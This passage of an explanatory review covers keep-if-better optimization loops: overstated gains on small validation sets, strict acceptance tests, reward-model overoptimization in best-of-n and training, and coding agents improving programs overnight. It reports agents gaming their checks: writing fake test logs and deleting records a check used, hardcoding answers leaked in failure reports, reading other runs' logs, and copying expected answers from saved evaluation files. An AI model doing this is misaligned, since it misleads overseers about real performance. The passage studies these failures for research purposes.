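The clearest finding is that inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 ($p = 0.058$).

The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains. This held on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the models hardly improved under any rule. They also expected loops with 16 items to make the model worse on Banking77, as had seemed to happen in the exploratory runs. Four of the eight runs lost accuracy, but the average loss was 0.6 points, well within the noise, while the selection score rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, that stricter acceptance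 rules would beat the plain one, failed.

The formula predicted the overstatement reasonably well. Its assumptions hold only in the first generation, before any decision has used the selection set. Hu and Tang took the spread and average effect of proposals from their earlier runs and corrected for looking only at accepted changes. For 16 items, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. For 64 items, the figures were 3.8 and 3.2. In individual settings the formula was off by several points, so the averages match closely partly because errors canceled out.

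Newer models and more elaborate methods have the same problem. Hu and Tang started Qwen3.5-4B with a competent instruction and let it revise that instruction using 16 items. The reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and stayed the same on Banking77. GEPA, a widely used tool that evolves instructions, returned a math program that scored 6.2 points higher than the original on 16 validation items but was actually 0.9 points worse.

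However, a small validation set did not always lead to a worse result. On TREC, GEPA's real gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation items, given the same total number of evaluations. With the smaller set, GEPA could try far more candidates, which seems to have made up for choosing less well among them.

### Stricter acceptance rules

The obvious remedy is to demand better evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The test compares the candidate with the incumbent on one item at a time and skips items that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate at each remaining item. The wealth grows by half if the candidate got the item right and halves if the incumbent did. The loop accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

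If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds no matter when the test stops, so the loop can accept a clearly better candidate after a few items. But the limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests a hundred useless changes may still accept about five of them.

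Shawn tried the test on Qwen2.5 models while a separate language model proposed one edit to their instructions per round. The loop chose between versions using 40 items, and Shawn checked the choices on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful line, and removing it was the only large improvement available. The plain rule accepted the removal but also accepted other changes, and 30% to 42% of all its accepted changes brought no improvement on the check. PACE accepted only the removal. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers were partly random. The plain rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of which were useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

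Hu and Tang tried three other strict rules in full runs:

- A standard significance test (McNemar's), which asks whether the candidate's wins over the incumbent outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the winner on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule, which shrinks each measured gain according to how good proposals had been in a pilot run.

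None of them reliably improved the final result. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the plain rule on average (95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. McNemar's test accepted three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 for the plain rule. Accepting so few changes did no harm on Banking77, where there was little to gain, but it lowered the result on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. PACE would have had a similar problem, since it needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items.

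The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they tested different situations. Shawn's experiments had either one very large improvement, which even a strict test can detect, or no large improvement, in which case it is best to change nothing. TREC had several real improvements of moderate size, and the strict tests missed many of them. A strict rule prevents bad changes mainly by accepting fewer changes of any kind. Hu and Tang saw this when they examined single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the plain rule accepted a change in 44% of decisions and lost an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule accepted a change in 8% of decisions and gained an average of 0.28 points, but 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, about the same share as for the plain rule.

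Having so few items also limits how well any rule can work. The theory paper *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) uses a standard result that the number of measurements needed to establish a difference grows with the error variance divided by the square of the difference. With a variance of 0.1 per item and a difference of 2 points (0.02), that ratio is 250.

### A lucky incumbent

The Bayesian rule was better than the plain one at single decisions, but not over a run of twenty generations. This is probably because the single decisions used fresh items, while the full runs kept reusing the same ones.

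Reusing a test set is a well-known hazard. Entrants in machine-learning competitions also submit many versions against the same test data. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a more reliable leaderboard for such competitions. Shawn explains why the standard remedies are poorly suited to an automatic loop. A larger test set only delays the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing. A statistical correction for multiple tests requires knowing in advance how many there will be. Fresh items for every round would work, but someone has to supply them.

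In a keep-if-better loop, though, reusing the same items also partly protects the search. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. Once a lucky version becomes the incumbent, its luck counts against every later candidate, unless the candidate is lucky on the same items. If the incumbent's score is 10 points too high, a candidate without such luck has to be more than 10 points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, and it adds a hidden threshold to the plain rule.

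Several of the researchers' observations are consistent with a hidden threshold. In the exploratory runs that scored every candidate, 61% of first-generation candidates scored higher than the incumbent, compared with 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the formula for fresh items. In one setting, the researchers removed the hidden threshold by drawing new items every generation. The loop then accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, a larger share of them was harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This comparison is limited evidence because there were only three runs and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

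Lock-in could also keep out real improvements. In generations 11 to 20, 16% of candidates beat the incumbent on the held-out items, but only 2.3% beat it by more than 1.8 points, about the size of the measurement error. So the loops may have missed many small improvements or hardly any. Hu and Tang did not directly test whether lock-in caused these patterns.

### Whether to measure the incumbent again

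A loop could try to correct an incumbent's lucky score by measuring the incumbent again before each comparison. Most mathematical work on evolutionary search with noise assumes the algorithm does this. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that a search may otherwise get stuck for a long time on an overrated solution because all its children appear worse.

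Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found that measuring again can be far more damaging. They studied the (1+1) algorithm on LeadingOnes, where the score of an $n$-bit string is the number of ones before the first zero. In their noise model, random bits may flip just before scoring, so the algorithm receives the score of a slightly different string. Sudholt had already proved that if this noise affects more than about $(\log n)/n^2$ of the evaluations, an algorithm that re-scores its parent every time has a running time that grows faster than any power of $n$. Antipov and Doerr proved that an algorithm that scores each string once and keeps that score still finds the optimum in time of order $n^2$, even if noise affects a constant share of evaluations. If one random bit flips in half of all evaluations, their upper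 bound is about $6n^2$ steps, compared with $n^2$ without noise.

The difference comes from the mistakes each version can make. An algorithm that reuses its parent's stored score can get stuck when that score is too high. But under this kind of noise, a string whose true score is that high is only a few flips away, and the algorithm will probably find it soon. An algorithm that re-scores its parent can also score it too low and replace it with a worse child. Near the optimum most children are worse, so this happens often and undoes much of the progress.

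Experiments on 512-bit strings, with noise in well over half of all evaluations, showed the same contrast. The algorithm that kept its original scores found the optimum in every run, while the one that re-scored had on average reached less than a tenth of the maximum score when its time ran out.

Other results depend heavily on the kind of noise and on the number of children:

| Noise | Problem and search | Incumbent's score | Result |
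|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits flip before scoring | LeadingOnes, one child | Measured again | Tolerates only very rare noise |
| Random bits flip before scoring | LeadingOnes, one child | Stored | Tolerates noise in a constant share of evaluations |
| Random bits flip before scoring | OneMax, number of children at least of order $\ln n$ | Measured again | Tolerates noise in a constant share of evaluations |
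| Normal error added to the score | OneMax, one child | Measured again | As fast as without noise for a variance up to $1/(4\log n)$, exponential time for a variance of 1 |
| Error fixed once for each string | OneMax, elitist search | Same either way | Slow, while comma selection is efficient |

Antipov and colleagues proved the result for many children and found that it also holds for comma selection. Keeping more parents can also help. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) simulated searches with normally distributed errors. Strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but slowed larger ones much less.

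None of these models quite matches a language model scored on a fixed set of test items. The last one in the table is the closest, since measuring an instruction again on the same items gives almost the same result. Re-scoring therefore helps only if the loop also draws new items. The argument for trusting the stored score also carries over only partly, because it assumes that some nearby solution is really as good as the inflated score suggests. If the language model is already close to its best possible accuracy, there may be no such instruction within reach, and the loop keeps the one that scored well by luck. That would be acceptable if the instruction were also a good one, but we can't determine that from its score.

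### Checking the result on unused items

Developers can leave the search unchanged and measure separately how much it achieved. Hu and Tang tried this by scoring only the original instruction and the incumbent after 19 generations, using items that the loop had never used for selection. The table compares this measurement with the loop's reported gain for 151 runs with 16 selection items. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points.

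| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, with each accepted gain shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit with 64 items takes a tenth as much scoring as the loop does on candidates, and it removes the bias. A single audit is still off by nearly as much as the typical gain, so Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose between versions. If developers run ten loops and keep the one with the best audit, the winner's curse applies to the audit too.

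Retesting the chosen behavior on unused items of the same kind corrects only for luck in its first score. Shawn notes that an acceptance test cannot confirm improvements that its items don't measure. It also cannot detect damage that they don't measure. The evolved sorting program that always returned an empty list would have passed any number of new tests that checked only whether its output was in order, because an empty list is always in order.

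## How true value changes as the search goes on

More testing can remove the luck from a score but not the proxy gap, whose size depends on how far the search has gone. Early gains in the score often reflect gains in true value, but later ones may come from flaws in the score. Researchers have studied this change closely in best-of-n sampling, the simplest way of keeping the best behavior found.

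### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The reward model is usually a second language model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so its score is a proxy for true value. The user would receive the same answer if the answers arrived one at a time and each replaced the incumbent only if it scored higher. Best-of-$n$ is therefore a keep-if-better loop in which every candidate comes from the original policy rather than from a change to the incumbent. A curve of true value against $n$ shows how good the incumbent is, on average, after $n$ candidates.

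The distance between best-of-n and the original policy has a simple formula. Rank the model's possible answers by score, and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $n$ answers has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which puts most of its weight near 1. The KL divergence from the original policy is then

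$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If some answers have tied scores, the divergence is at most this large.

| $n$ | KL divergence | Share of answers the average winner outscores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds at most 2.3 to the divergence. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely, because it returns one of the $n$ samples. If the model writes a particular answer once in a million tries, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a thousand.

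In that sense best-of-n stays close to the original policy, but the selection is still strong. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a top score. Best-of-1,000 then returns such an answer 63% of the time. Such flaws are also to be expected among the top-ranked answers. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization leads to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

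In the earlier example with ten score levels, true value equals the score up to 8, but is 3 at score 9 and −20 at score 10. Suppose one answer in 1,000 scores 10, one in 100 scores 9, and the rest are spread evenly across scores 1 to 8.

| $n$ | 1 | 4 | 9 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Average true value | 4.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 4.0 | −11.5 |

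The average true value is highest at $n = 9$. The proxy score keeps rising smoothly after that, so you can't tell from it that the best stopping point has passed.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Drawing this curve for a real model requires the true value of a great many answers, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons to serve as proxies, then checked the results against the gold model. The systems were GPT-3 models, which are long out of date, but later work still builds on the curves.

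The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast true value rises at first, and $\beta$ reflects how fast the gains fade. Each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, the researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then successfully predicted the curve up to $n = 60{,}000$.

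By the first formula, best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the $d$ of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at $n = 64$, that takes about 890,000 answers per prompt, so few developers would get there by accident. Reinforcement learning can get there more easily. In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and by the second formula the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the $d$ of the peak. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its entire gain after about 2,700.

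Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline milder. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed noise alone would not make the curve turn down. They also estimate what developers could gain by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy as they go. Splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final score if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round, though they did not test this.

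### Whether the curve turns only once

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that for best-of-n and similar methods, true value changes direction at most once as the search goes on. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under this theorem, true value that starts to fall after rising will not recover, but it may recover if it has been falling from the start.

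As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose the average true value of answers at position $u$ in the ranking is $u-u^{10}+u^{100}$. Under best-of-n, the average of $u^k$ is $n/(n+k)$, so the average true value is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+10}+\frac{n}{n+100}.$$

This peaks at 0.55 for $n = 4$, falls to 0.45 at about $n = 26$, and then climbs toward 1. The theorem does hold if true value changes direction at most once moving up the ranking. That is the case for the ten score levels, and it seems plausible for a reward model that is reliable on ordinary answers and fails on extreme ones. But developers can't check this assumption about the proxy's flaw by looking at the proxy scores.

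If there is a single peak, it lies where the average true value stops rising. Writing $r(u)$ for the true value at position $u$, the condition for best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, solves this for $n$ using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The same sample works for every $n$ because the density $nu^{n-1}$ determines each answer's weight.

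The condition is easier to interpret for a softer rule, which picks one of the $n$ answers at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. This rule ignores the scores when $\lambda = 0$ and approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ grows. Raising $\lambda$ increases the expected true value as long as higher scores still go with higher true value among the answers the rule would return. At the peak, the covariance between score and true value is zero. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about $n = 50$ on, the softer rule with the best $\lambda$ gave a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

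The sample of true scores has to include answers that the proxy overrates. In the example with ten score levels, a random sample of 100 answers has a one-in-three chance of containing none that score 9 or 10. Proxy score and true value then agree perfectly on the sample, so the calculation gives the largest possible $n$ as the best choice. The method is therefore better suited to common flaws, such as a preference for long answers, than to rare, disastrous ones.

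### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect unreliable reward model scores without using any true scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of adjustment pessimism because it lowers estimates where data are scarce.

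They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 answers per problem. The small network had learned only from answers to GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
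| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty cut the decline from nearly 8 points to 1.5 and raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, which includes many problems outside mathematics, the reward model was so misleading that Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring it and returning the most ordinary-looking answer.

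The penalty measures how familiar an answer looks, which helps as long as familiar answers tend to be right. For one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The penalty would also lower the rank of an unusual answer that was better than the ordinary ones. A more accurate network does not necessarily make the penalty work better. Versions with about half the prediction error ended with lower accuracy on GSM8K (78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%), apparently because they also predicted the unusual answers well.

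### Stopping before true value falls

Early stopping applies the same idea to training by ending the run while true value is still rising. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They first simulated small environments, such as grids that an agent walks across, with many randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

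They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The expected proxy reward and the expected true reward are each a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase in the space of frequencies. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. But the frequencies have limits, and when the search reaches one it has to turn in a new direction, which may lower the true reward.

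As a simplified example, suppose an assistant gives useful answers at a rate $x$ and flatters its users at a rate $y$, each between 0 and 1. User ratings equal $2x+y$, while the true value is $2x-y$. Training starts at $x=y=0.2$ and moves in the direction that raises ratings fastest, which increases $x$ twice as fast as $y$. By the time $x$ reaches 1, true value has risen from 0.2 to 1.4. After that, only more flattery can raise the ratings, which go from 2.6 to 3 while true value drops to 1.

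Karwowski and colleagues assume that designers know an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between proxy and true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}\;<\;\sin\theta\,\times\,(\text{the same ratio before any limit applies}).$$

Once progress on the proxy has slowed this much, further training would make at least one of the possible true rewards within the angle $\theta$ worse. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees, and its sine is 0.8. The gain per unit of distance is 2.24 at first, so the threshold is 1.79. The gain drops to 1 when $x$ reaches its limit, and training stops with a true value of 1.4. That is better than 1 but short of the best possible value of 2, which requires useful answers and no flattery.

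With a correct bound, the rule prevented the decline in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any of the possible true rewards would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. If the bound is too small, the rule can fail completely. If designers believed that the angle in the example was at most 20 degrees, they would use a threshold of 0.76, and training would continue to the end.

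A reliable bound is hard to get because designers must already know a good deal about how the proxy behaves in situations that nobody has seen yet. In a comment on a forum post about the work, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about proxies that stop working altogether outside familiar conditions. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes was no longer even a rough measure of what the British wanted. One of the researchers replied that such a proxy may seem close to the true reward under ordinary behavior and still be at a large angle to it, since the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, but conceded that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate.

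### Catastrophe and limited capability

Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers would have to tell an agent about what they want before it was safe to let it maximize. They compare two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designers' wishes. The second is the value that results when an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximizes a goal unrelated to those wishes. They assume the second is much lower, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V$ between the two.

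Let $\epsilon$ be the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. To keep the result above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\epsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

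bits of information about the true value. The bracket grows with the amount of information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because that outcome may be out of reach, so the designers have to describe many alternatives.

To illustrate, suppose $V = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, so the bracket is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the designers must supply 4 billion bits. A person who says which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit, so they would need at least 4 billion comparisons. But if $p$ is one in a thousand, 4,000 bits might be enough. In their own illustration, Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

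The value of $p$ depends on the most doubtful assumption, that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the agent still can't infer anything about one group from another. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ stays tiny even then, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is reasonable for narrow groups, but a capable agent could almost always reach a broad group such as "the power stays on and little else changes". For such groups, $p$ is close to 1 and the theorem requires very little information. So how strong the argument is depends on whether human values can be described in broad categories or need endless exceptions.

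The theorems also assume that the designers fix the proxy in advance, that the proxy depends only on outcomes, and that the agent finds the exact maximum. They don't cover designers who revise the proxy as they watch the agent, or who train a system to imitate people's actions. They also don't cover trained systems whose policies no longer change, which may or may not behave as if they were maximizing something. Marklund and colleagues leave these systems to future work.

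Their result on limited capability starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts probability toward those with a higher proxy score, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shift. Unless the starting policies are all equally good, some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero beat the first baseline, however little information the designers can supply. For a small $\lambda$, the gain in true value is about $\lambda$ times the covariance between proxy score and true value among the starting policies, so a slight shift helps if the two are positively correlated, even weakly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designers' own proxy is suitable or that the gain is large enough to matter. It also doesn't provide a way to find the right $\lambda$, which would take measurements of true value, as with the softer version of best-of-n.

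### Which version to keep

Once a search has passed its peak in true value, it has already found the policy its designers would prefer. A plain keep-if-better loop then discards that policy because a worse one has a higher proxy score. Saving every incumbent is easy, but the designers can't use the proxy score to choose which one to go back to, because it ranks the latest one first.

They need a second signal, such as an expert's judgment or a slow and expensive test, and they need it for surprisingly few versions. When all candidates come from the original policy, the $i$-th one beats all its predecessors with probability $1/i$. The expected number of incumbents among 1,000 candidates is therefore

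$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{1000}\approx 7.5.$$

Suppose the incumbents in a run had scores of 4, 7, 8 and 10 on the ten-level scale. The loop ends up with the last one, which has a true value of −20. A reviewer who examined all four would keep the third, with a true value of 8. As with an audit on unused items, this works only as long as the search doesn't use the reviewer's results to select candidates. Otherwise, later candidates can be accepted by exploiting the reviewer's mistakes.

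## AI agents that keep only improvements

Programmers have tools that save every version of a program and can restore any of them. This makes it easy to build a keep-if-better loop around a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. The agent changes some code, runs a fixed test, and commits the change if the score improved or reverts it if not. Such a loop can test a hundred changes overnight without supervision.

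Unlike random mutation or best-of-n sampling, a coding agent can look at why its last attempt failed, and often at the test itself, before it proposes the next change. This makes the search far more efficient, but it also lets the agent find a flaw in the score by reading, whereas a blind search would find it only by chance. Most of the systems below use a similar acceptance rule, yet some produced real improvements and others mostly produced higher scores without real improvement. Much of the difference seems to come from what the agent could see, what it could change, and whether the system used hidden data to choose which version to keep.

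### A loop that runs overnight

The clearest example is *autoresearch*, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released in March. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent is not supposed to change it. The second contains the whole program for training a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains written instructions for the agent, and the human edits it.

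Each experiment trains a model for five minutes and then measures how well it predicts validation text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. That allows about twelve experiments an hour. The fixed time keeps the agent from improving its score by training for longer. But the five-minute score is an imperfect proxy, because a change that helps early in training may not help in a longer run. Karpathy notes that the results also depend on the machine, because the loop searches for the best model that a particular computer can train in that time.

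According to Fortune (2026), an agent that Karpathy ran for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applying all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model cut its training time by 11%. A loop that compares hundreds of versions on the same validation text will overstate its gains, as Hu and Tang's loops did, so it was important to check the improvements on a model that the loop had not used for selection.

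### Keeping an archive instead of one incumbent

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent improve its own code. The first agent was a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests this copy, the child, on programming tasks. If the child works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

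Like the extra slot in Rudolph's algorithm, the archive always keeps the best agent, but the system can continue from any other. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so almost a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. The first agent had scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the smaller set wasn't easier.

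Most of the improvement was real, however, and carried over to other models. The researchers had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the SWE-bench search. When they switched both agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the final one solved 59.5%.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them. This is some evidence for keeping an archive, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the archive against such a loop. Their comparison run always built on its latest working version, even if that version was worse than the one before. It performed poorly, as one would expect from a search that can lose its best solution and cannot return to it.

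The same project produced a clear case of reward hacking. Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says that agents sometimes wrote a fake test log and later treated it as proof that their code worked. The researchers tried to fix this by having the system optimize a new score, with a maximum of 2, for agents that used their tools properly. One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes to its code, but the faking continued. That agent had removed the records that the check relied on, although its instructions told it not to.

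A loop that kept only the highest score would have discarded the better agent and kept the one that had defeated the check. The archive kept both agents and a history of every change, and the researchers found the problem by reading that history. They had hidden the check from the agents during self-modification, and Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of hacking happened more often when the check was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough because the agents' own code still produced the records the check used.

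### Two coding agents in the same loop

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues ran a loop like Karpathy's on a practical problem from their service, which helps people memorize the Quran. Speech recognition software turns each recording into imperfect text, and a program then has to identify the verses and divide the text among them, or report that the recording is not a recitation. The researchers had 258 recordings with correct answers. Their score adds up three error rates, so lower is better. A program that never gives an answer scores 2.

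They gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. In all six runs, the agents arrived at the same general method, which standardizes the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then aligns the text with the verses.

After that the runs diverged. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with scores of 0.062 to 0.088. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.005 to 0.010. After 13 experiments its lead was much smaller, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044. Much of its later improvement came from adding special cases for individual recordings. The three final Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, and the Claude Code programs contained none. A few of these numbers may have had a legitimate use, since the count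 included every verse number written out in the code.

Nothing in the instructions prohibited this. The loop scored programs on the same recordings that the agents were working with, and whenever a program made a mistake, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers. For the second study, the researchers made four changes at once:

- They set aside 107 recordings as a test set and let the loop use only the other 151.
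- They removed the correct answers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the test set and explained that memorized answers would not help there.
- They ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

The final programs in the new runs contained no hardcoded verse numbers. The last column of the table leaves out mistakes about whether a recording is a recitation. The test set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, so one such mistake added 0.5 to a score.

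| Run in the second study | Experiments | Score on the loop's recordings | Score on the test set | Test set, verse errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

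The researchers expected Codex's solutions to transfer badly, but they did better than Claude Code's on verse errors. The second Codex run stopped early. The other two runs included more than twice as many experiments and reached a score more than five times better on the loop's own recordings, but all three did about equally well on the test set. The extra optimization appears to have neither helped nor hurt. True value leveled off here, whereas it collapsed in the ten-policy example.

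It isn't clear which of the four changes stopped the memorization. In their conclusion, the researchers credit the paragraph that told the agents about the test set, but they acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot separate the effects. The acceptance rule is an unlikely explanation, because the loop still kept whatever scored better on its own 151 recordings, and memorized answers would still have raised that score. The changes were to the information the agents had. The results also don't show that one company's agent is more honest than the other's. Askarbekuly and colleagues cite two benchmarks, EvilGenie and SpecBench, as showing that both agents hardcode answers under some conditions.

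The best program has since replaced the service's hand-built one. It scored 0.079 on the test set, compared with 0.760 for the old program, which the researchers describe as a tenfold improvement. But 0.5 of the old program's score came from one recording that it mistook for a recitation. On verse errors alone, the new program was just over three times better.

### What the agent can reach

Askarbekuly and colleagues made the fourth change, the fresh copies, because one Codex run had used the shared version history to read the logs of earlier runs and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Claude Code had also twice saved notes for "future runs" in a memory that persists between sessions. No instruction prohibited either action. The researchers discarded the affected runs of the second study and removed the access instead of adding a rule against using it.

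A similar opening had larger effects in a set of commercial systems. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops that rewrite the instructions of AI agents, mostly agents that review contracts. In early runs, the agents worked in folders that also held saved results from previous evaluations. They found these files, opened them, and copied out the expected answers. On one set of 47 cases they passed 100%. In a clean environment without tools, the same agent passed 68.1%. (Losing its tools may have cost the agent some cases that it could have solved legitimately, so the difference may not be entirely due to copying.)

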